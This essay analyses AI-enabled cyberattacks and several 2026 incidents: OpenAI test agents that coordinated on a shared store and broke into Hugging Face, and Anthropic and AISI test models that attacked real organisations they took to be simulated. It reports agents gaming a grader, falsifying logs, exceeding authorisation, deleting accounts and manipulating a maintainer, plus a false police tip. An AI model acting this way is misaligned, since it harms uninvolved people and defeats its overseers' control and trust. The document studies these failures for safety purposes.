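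The danger is greater when many organisations depend on one system. Amazon saw signs that some of the FortiGate firewalls belonged to managed service providers, companies that run computer networks for many clients. Anthropic reports that criminals, probably affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another attack on a software provider exposed data from thousands of customer organisations. The intruders at an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in car chargers in customers' homes. If they could, a single break-in gave them some control over physical equipment in many places.

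An attacker can break into a shared system by chance. If one victim in 200 provides services to 200 other organisations, 600 random break-ins will on average include three such providers and put 600 more organisations at risk. The attacker then has to recognise the opportunity and get deeper into the provider's network, which is where the FortiGate attacker usually failed.

Widely used software is another shared system. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a program that Google believes someone developed with AI to attack a flaw the software's maker didn't know about. The attacker planned to use the program widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. Anthropic reports that a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, had AI agents search security products around the clock for unknown flaws.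 The agents guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an attack, and revised it on a laboratory copy of the product until it worked. One such process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

A flaw of this kind could let an attacker damage thousands of organisations at once, so they could not easily help one another recover. But an attacker with access would need to take further steps to cause damage on that scale, and most of the criminals described here wanted data or money rather than destruction. Relatively few systems could kill many people or cost billions if they failed, and their owners probably defend them better than the average online shop is defended. An attacker who set out to disable one of these systems would again have to get into a specific target.

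## How did a false belief lead AI agents to attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. They were mainly looking for clues about a grader that they believed would read the records of their work, but no such grader existed. A false belief here means a wrong proposition that a system states or acts on, whether or not the system is conscious. The attack exposed credentials and private data but was far from a catastrophe. It matters to the argument from unreliability because the agents got deep into a particular company's systems even though they were wrong about why they needed to.

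Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both published on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and the transcripts of their runs, including their written reasoning.

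### A test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were taking a hacking test introduced in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). It has 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In each task, the agent receives a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into a working attack. To prove it succeeded, the agent submits a "flag", a secret string that it should be able to read only by breaking in.

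In the published version of the test, a second AI system reads the record of each attempt and rejects it if the agent captured the right flag by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes.

Some of the tasks are impossible, because a flaw that can crash a program may not let an attacker do anything more. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but did not know which tasks were impossible. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, they later estimated that 30 to 40 per cent could not be solved. OpenAI reports that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. This figure may be lower because OpenAI's version of the tasks did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so it could count a task as solved when the agent had used the wrong flaw.

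From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended each agent to work alone without internet access. But all the agents could fetch software from the same internal store. Agents given impossible tasks searched this store for another way to pass, noticed traces of one another, and began leaving messages there.

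About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents could not solve an impossible task by persisting, so they kept looking for ways around it.

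### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. In May, agents in training left notes for one another in the software store, and some used it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the store. A security alert the next day led staff to the test, where they found the agents using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

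On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to the store that it stopped working. Staff investigated and found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaw that the agents had used and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours after the first agents in the new runs started, some were exchanging messages again.

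Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that its leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how important the communication was. It accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The repairs in early July closed one route out of the sandbox, but the new runs still had impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared store.

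### A correct answer that the agents were afraid to use

The main message board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, after an agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Within an hour, another agent suggested that the test generated its flags by a predictable method. A third agent later captured a real flag and confirmed that it matched the computed one. Agents could then compute the flag for any of their tasks. Submitting it would have earned full marks, as Wijk and colleagues understand OpenAI's set-up.

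But the agents believed the computed flag would get them disqualified. Their instructions said they would fail if they used any flaw except the intended one, and they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a judge that checks for this. They expected a grader to search their transcripts for the first appearance of the flag and see that it had not come from a genuine attack. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its computed flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

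The agents reasonably inferred this belief from what people had written, rather than hallucinating it, and a careful human reader might well have done the same. They were wrong because OpenAI had left out a part of the test that its instructions implied was there. Even a system that reasons well can act on a false belief if its information is wrong, so more reliable reasoning alone would not have prevented this mistake.

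An agent with an impossible task could still have submitted its computed flag as a last resort, since it would otherwise certainly fail. But while it had budget left, it had a reason to look for something better. Because of the false belief, the agents spent days researching how to deceive the grader on a task they could have finished in hours. Wijk and colleagues did not establish what most of the agents eventually submitted.

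### Trial and error by a group

Three hours after the main board began, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That second agent became the main coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. It assigned other agents to look for ways to replace the target software with an easier version, alter the records the grader would read, or interfere with the grading itself.

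Repeated attempts are much more effective when agents share their findings. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of finding a way to do something. If they work alone, only two or three will find it on average. But there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one will, and if it posts working instructions, all the others can use them. The real agents were not independent, since most ran on the same model, but many of them started from different tasks.

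The group could also run experiments that weren't worth the risk to the agent running them. In one case, an agent volunteered to try to force its environment to restart, although this might permanently end its run. It announced the experiment and never reported back. Other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment, so the group ruled out that method after losing one agent.

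The coordinator later assigned agents to recruit others for such experiments, especially those with little budget left. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to go ahead, arguing that the volunteer was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the information would save hundreds. The results stayed on the message board after a volunteer's run ended, whereas an agent working alone would have learned nothing from a test that ended its own run.

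Many of the agents' efforts failed. The agents wanted to know why their environments sometimes restarted, because they hoped a restart would load their modified target software. They first suspected memory errors, but dropped the idea when restarts occurred without heavy memory use. One agent then claimed that restarts came at regular intervals and told the others to prepare for the next one. Its prediction failed, and other agents quickly rejected the claim. A similar forecast two days later persuaded some agents to rush their experiments, but no restart came at the predicted time.

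The agents also built easier versions of many targets but never got the test to use one. Wijk and colleagues think it plausible that this plan could never have worked. They found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. For example, the agents had rules for vetoing risky proposals, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

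### From the message board to Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts at ExploitGym, and these might show how the grader worked. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset there that contained another model's attempts at a similar test. The next morning, a different agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet.

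For the rest of that day, agents tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets, but most got no reply or ran into Hugging Face's defences against bots. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board.

The share of agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. That figure covers 533 agents active on the board at the time, some of which may have joined only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all. Over the next two days, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. During the wider effort, some agents falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

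The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

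The false belief helps explain both motives. The agents could already compute their flags, so they needed a full solution mainly to convince the imagined grader that they had solved the task properly. If they had known that nobody would check, most would have had little reason to go to Hugging Face.

But the belief does not explain why the agents were willing to break in. In May, agents in unrelated training tasks had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials, once while looking for a missing file. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for using off-limits parts of their environment. The agents would probably have caused trouble somewhere even if they had known how the test worked.

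The agents also knew that the attack was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

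### How the attack ended

The agents stopped for reasons other than realising their mistake. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI analyst identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them took the resulting error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

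Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert there on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI found credentials in the agents' files that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and blocked the test from running. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

### How reliable is the investigation?

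According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, how badly the attack damaged Hugging Face's security, or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls.

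The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One analyst missed a lot of data while preparing a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which could make those agents seem more impressive or less deceptive than they were. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have caught them.

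There is good evidence that the transcripts cover nearly all the agents that used the board. To check this, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them and a likely author for six more. The account of the agents' motives is weaker, because it depends on an AI system's interpretation of written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced an agent.

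The investigators understood from how OpenAI had set up the test that no grader read the transcripts. OpenAI is in a good position to know, but the investigators do not describe testing the grader themselves. If they were wrong, the agents' belief was true, though that would not make the attack on Hugging Face any more justified.

### What the agents could test and what they could not

The agents were most accurate about things they could test immediately. They could run a command to test a theory about how a piece of software worked, or compare a computed flag with a captured one. Other agents reproduced important findings, which helped separate real discoveries from errors.

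| Belief | How agents could test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test generates flags by a predictable method | Compare a computed flag with a captured one | Correct |
| Environments restart at regular intervals | Wait for the predicted restart | The prediction failed |
| Hugging Face might host part of the test | Search its private systems | They found no connection |
| A grader will read the transcripts | No test available before submitting | Wrong, but the belief survived |

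The agents' belief about the grader persisted because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. An agent that submitted the computed flag would have passed, but neither it nor the other agents would have found out. OpenAI's version of the test had a verifier that checked the flag, but the agents never saw its results.

Some agents tried to get around this by arranging for information about the grading to reach the board after their runs ended. After many failures, one attempt revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader. Wijk and colleagues report no case in which an agent's pass-or-fail result reached the board, although they could not find out how the last attempt went. Even the full command might not have settled the question, because the agents could still have supposed that a second grader would read the transcripts elsewhere.

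The agents could therefore check whether a trick worked, but not whether it brought them closer to their goal. For example, they could see that they had altered a record, but not whether the change would fool a grader. They still steadily improved at a project that had no purpose, because they got feedback on each small step.

An agent that can check its beliefs only by acting on the world may also do harm while finding out that one is false. The main coordinator thought it unlikely that Hugging Face hosted part of the test, but assigned agents to look for a connection anyway. They found none, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack. Trial and error corrected the agents, but only after they had gone further into another company's systems.

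The agents also had a poor understanding of the task's purpose, or at least it had little effect on what they did. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so an honest failure on an impossible task would have been informative, while a faked pass was misleading. The agents knew that cheating was not intended, yet they acted as if a pass was worth almost any effort. It is hard to say whether they misunderstood what OpenAI wanted or understood it and pursued a high score regardless. They could not have learned from the result of any command that an honest failure was acceptable.

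### Does the attack show that harm requires a good world model?

A defender of the argument from unreliability can reply that these agents were highly competent. They discovered previously unknown software flaws and attacked a real company's production systems. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to high-level access across several parts in under 13 hours. Agents with a poor model of computers could not have done this. An agent that shared the false belief but was bad at hacking would probably have used up its budget inside the sandbox.

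This reply is largely right. The attack does not show that blind trial and error is enough to break into a well-run company. The agents began with extensive knowledge of software and improved it through experiments. Lu and colleagues' work on partial world models would suggest that the agents needed an accurate understanding of the steps the break-in depended on, and they had one.

But the attack also shows how narrow that requirement is. The agents broke into Hugging Face while wrong or badly informed about how OpenAI would grade them, whether Hugging Face had anything useful, and whether success there would bring them closer to a pass. The argument's first premise, that models often mispredict what their actions will do, was true of the agents' larger plans. But they mostly predicted the effects of their individual commands correctly, and that was enough to get them in.

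As the argument predicts, the agents failed to find the general way to deceive the grader that they had spent days looking for, and by 13 July the attack had given them nothing that helped. A long plan to cause a catastrophe could fail in the same way if it depended on a belief that the agents could not check. But the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect of the search, so it did not depend on the search succeeding. Such a side effect could become a catastrophe only if the agents broke into systems that controlled something far more dangerous than datasets and code.

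## What happens when agents misjudge whether their targets are real?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that it was a real company. In other incidents in 2026, agents attacked real organisations after deciding, often against the evidence, that the organisations were simulated or part of the exercise. An agent that cannot tell a real company from a simulated one has a poor world model in a way that matters greatly for safety. In these incidents, such errors removed a reason to stop, whereas the argument from unreliability assumes that they offer protection. The damage in every case was limited and far from catastrophic.

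### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three cases. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

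All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same partner, Irregular. Each model had to retrieve a hidden flag from a fictional organisation's computers. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Its instructions set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic later reported that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

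Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. The company had almost the same name as the fictional target, and the model came across its website after failing to find the flag in the intended place. It took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package's intended target was the fictional company, but 15 real systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

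An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's systems. Much later, it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also got administrator access to an unrelated organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model ran out of tokens.

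### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models there was no internet, so they had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations. The main evidence for this conclusion was the models' written reasoning, in which they often referred to the internet as simulated.

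Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) added two faults in the models themselves. They might have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. By September, Anthropic was calling these faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

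Anthropic still thinks that isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented the incidents. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done.

The July explanation had never fitted Opus 4.7 well. In its reasoning, the model described the company's website as real, and it attacked the site anyway. When researchers later paused the transcript and questioned it, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. It seems to have assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. It misjudged what it was allowed to do, and it almost never questioned that on its own.

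### Changing the evidence

Anthropic tested how much the false belief mattered by editing the evidence about whether the internet was real and replaying parts of the transcripts. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, stronger evidence that it was real should have made it less likely to attack.

One set of replays started just before the model committed to publishing the package. When the researchers added signs that the target was real, the model said it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without the signs.

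In a blunter edit, one line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 never continued with its original route to publishing the package in these replays. In 22 per cent of them, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

The false belief was therefore part of the cause, because the model dropped its original plan once that belief was completely removed. But it carried on while it merely doubted that its targets were fake, and stopped only when the evidence showed conclusively that they were real. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent when the researchers asked why it was going ahead. Anthropic asked the same question whenever the model admitted that it might cause harm. The model went back to claiming it was certain it would not 56 per cent of the time,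 and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

A 5 per cent chance that the target is real is high for an action like this. An agent that took that chance 14 times, with independent odds, would more likely than not attack a real organisation at least once. The harm came from a lack of care as well as a false belief, because a careful agent would have stopped on much weaker evidence that the target was real.

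The model's belief that it was in a simulation was also hard to justify. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described what it saw as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. It described what it saw as part of the simulation for 72 per cent and made no comment either way for 27 per cent. Those missing comments could explain some of the gap, since a busy model has little reason to mention whether a page is real. The model could therefore recognise a real system when asked about one, and a test of that ability alone would have missed the danger.

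Mythos 5 also seems to have kept going partly because it was already under way. When researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

It is unclear whether the model knew it was deceiving itself. *AI Safety* (2026) concludes from the agents' written reasoning that in many of these incidents they sensed they were doing something bad and rationalised it. Anthropic reached a more cautious conclusion after examining the model's internal activity, where it found weak hints of unspoken doubt but no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

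The research model considered the question more carefully. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In July, Anthropic had described the model's eventual decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

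The model's overall chance of stopping could still grow as it takes more actions, just as an attacker's overall chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic notes that the chances may instead be closely linked, in which case the model could continue indefinitely. Even if they are independent, most of the harm might occur before the model stopped.

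### The AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 also acted against real people in a British test. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in all, according to its *Incident Report*. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

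Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with 1 in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in 44 for the other five models combined. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so there were fewer than 19 separate events.

That agent wrongly assumed that a public open-source project was connected with its task. Over about 34 hours, it proposed malicious code to the project and used invented identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment (diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison, 2026). AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it said that in several cases the margin between failure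 and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that the task had no solution within the permitted limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and this may have contributed to agents overstepping the limits. But some agents overstepped them even with correct instructions for a solvable task.

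The instructions also encouraged persistence. A reader commenting on security expert Bruce Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes a line from the prompt in the technical report that begins "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and goes on to suggest trying different methods and tools. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid manipulating people. After reading the prompt, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them.

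This explains the agents' effort better than their choice of victims. A human tester with the same instructions would hardly take them as permission to deceive strangers. If all seven models received that line, it was also not enough by itself to make a model overstep, because five never did. The same reader notes that Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any run in which it overstepped.

### Saying one thing and doing another

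AISI's alignment researchers later recreated the open-source attack in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*). They took the agent's summary of its earlier work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

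After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear line stopped Mythos 5. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, whereas AISI scattered its additions through a long summary of past work. Anthropic's own reminders lost much of their effect within three turns.

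Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, though it may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

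Asking a model directly about harm draws its attention to a subject it may never raise on its own during a task. Models explicitly considered the possibility of harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked. In the other runs, they stated no belief about harm, true or false, that could explain the attack.

When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and saw none for the opposite conclusion. Random mistakes would probably have gone both ways, so these errors look like bias.

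### The false murder tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. There it posed as someone with information about a killing and submitted a false tip (Viviani, 2026, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*).

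The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

In this case, the model reached real detectives just by filling in a form, without any hacking or long plan. It was free to choose something harmless, so an impossible task doesn't explain what it did. It may have treated the form as practice material. Either way, Anthropic had asked the model to invent actions and given it live internet access to carry them out.

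### Three explanations

The incidents suggest three explanations for why an agent harms a real target in what it describes as an exercise. It may misunderstand its situation, it may not care enough whether it has misunderstood, or it may be so set on finishing an impossible task that it tries anything. Each explanation implies a different way to reduce the harm.

| Explanation | What should reduce the harm | Evidence so far |
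|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture | Clear information about what is real and permitted | Blunt statements usually worked, but hints did little to stop Mythos 5 |
| Indifference | Raising the cost of a mistake, or requiring a check first | Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real |
| Persistence | A solvable task, or an accepted way to give up | The research model gave up when it could, but some agents overstepped on solvable tasks |

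The research model provides the strongest evidence for persistence. Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, and it used this every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Starting from a later point, after it had begun to question whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6, by contrast, had tried to stop from the start, but its command for stopping was broken, so it could only continue.

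Persistence can also lead an agent to mistake a real target for a simulated one. When researchers showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it did not attack them, but it always began searching for another target that it could regard as simulated. An agent like this could keep correcting its mistakes about one company after another until it wrongly concluded that one was simulated.

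Opus 4.7's behaviour looks more like the result of a mistaken belief about what it was permitted to do. It acted against the website in about two-thirds of replays, and adding proof that the company was real barely changed that rate. A notice on the site forbidding access cut it to 23 per cent, and a forceful message from the user cut it to zero. The notice reduced more serious actions, such as changing data, from 21 to 2 per cent, and actions that only read data from 48 to 21 per cent. This is some evidence against complete indifference, since the model held back most where the harm would be greatest.

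Better experiments could further distinguish between the explanations. To measure persistence, testers could give a model solvable and unsolvable versions of the same exercise, with and without encouragement to keep trying. AISI's faulty prompts accidentally created an experiment of this kind. It would be useful to know the share of runs that overstepped under each version, although a small sample would provide only weak evidence.

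To detect indifference, testers could give the agent an easy, reliable way to find out whether a target is real. An honestly mistaken agent should use it, at least before doing anything irreversible, while an indifferent agent would skip the check, especially if the answer might end its task. Testers could also keep the evidence the same and vary the possible damage. A careful agent would require stronger evidence that it is in a simulation before deleting records than before opening a public page.

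Such tests have a basic weakness because they must be simulated to be safe. In Anthropic's re-creation of the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that correctly recognises a simulation has harmed nobody, so these figures may overstate how often it would harm a real company. But the incidents show that it is also unsafe to assume a model would leave real companies alone, because models can mistake the real internet for a simulation.

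Evidence from training suggests that persistence and biased reasoning are linked. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy on a broader set of exercises in respecting limits. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

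Which of these explanations is correct affects how much a better world model would improve safety. More accurate information would prevent many attacks by an agent that holds back whenever it knows a target is real, but it would only improve the attacks of an agent that doesn't care whether its targets are real.

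## How much harm can people do by acting on confident falsehoods?

The agents in these incidents acted on their false beliefs themselves, so their own abilities limited the damage. A model can also cause harm just by stating something false, if a person or institution that believes it has the power and skill to act on it. For example, a hospital that believes a wrong dose is safe already has the drug and the staff to give it to a patient.

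The model takes only one step here and people carry out the rest, perhaps very reliably, so the premise that errors add up does not apply. The harm depends mainly on how much power the believers have and whether anyone checks the claim before they act. The spies who used Claude in 2025 did check its findings, which took time but protected them from relying on findings it had made up.

People may check a more accurate model less, so greater accuracy may not reduce the number of false statements they act on. Suppose half of one model's statements are false and its users catch 90 per cent of the false ones. Only 5 per cent of another model's statements are false, but its users trust it and catch none. In both cases, people act on five false statements out of every 100 statements the model makes.

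### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models make up facts. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that most tests reward guessing, because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank one. This test subtracts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

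Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing its wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version of the firm's test that leaves out questions most models had mastered, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest rate, 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 per cent. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, which means that when Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about six times in ten, rather than a partial answer or a refusal.

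The share of Astra's answers that are false can be much lower than 59 per cent, because it also depends on how many questions the model knows the answers to. If a model with that rate knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100, it will get about 24 of the other 40 wrong, so about 28 per cent of the answers it gives will be false (ignoring partial answers). If it knows the answers to 90, only about 6 per cent of the answers it gives will be false.

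Rates from different tests are not comparable either. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and changed it to 2 per cent the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). That figure is for a slightly older model and comes from OpenAI's own measurements, so it does not contradict the 59 per cent. No hallucination rate measures whether a user would believe the false answer or whether anything important depends on it.

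### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong advice persuades people. In their third experiment, 420 students answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and an AI assistant then advised them on five of the questions. On all of the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it argued against the student's own correct answer, which students were on average 95 per cent sure of. The table shows how many students gave up that answer after talking with the assistant.

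| What students learned after each question | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more wary of the assistant that had misled them. Without that feedback, they trusted it about as much as the one that had always been right (the difference between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant). The agents that attacked Hugging Face also lacked feedback when they could not see how the test graded their answers. But feedback also made students trust the assistant with a perfect record so much that two-thirds of them followed its first falsehood.

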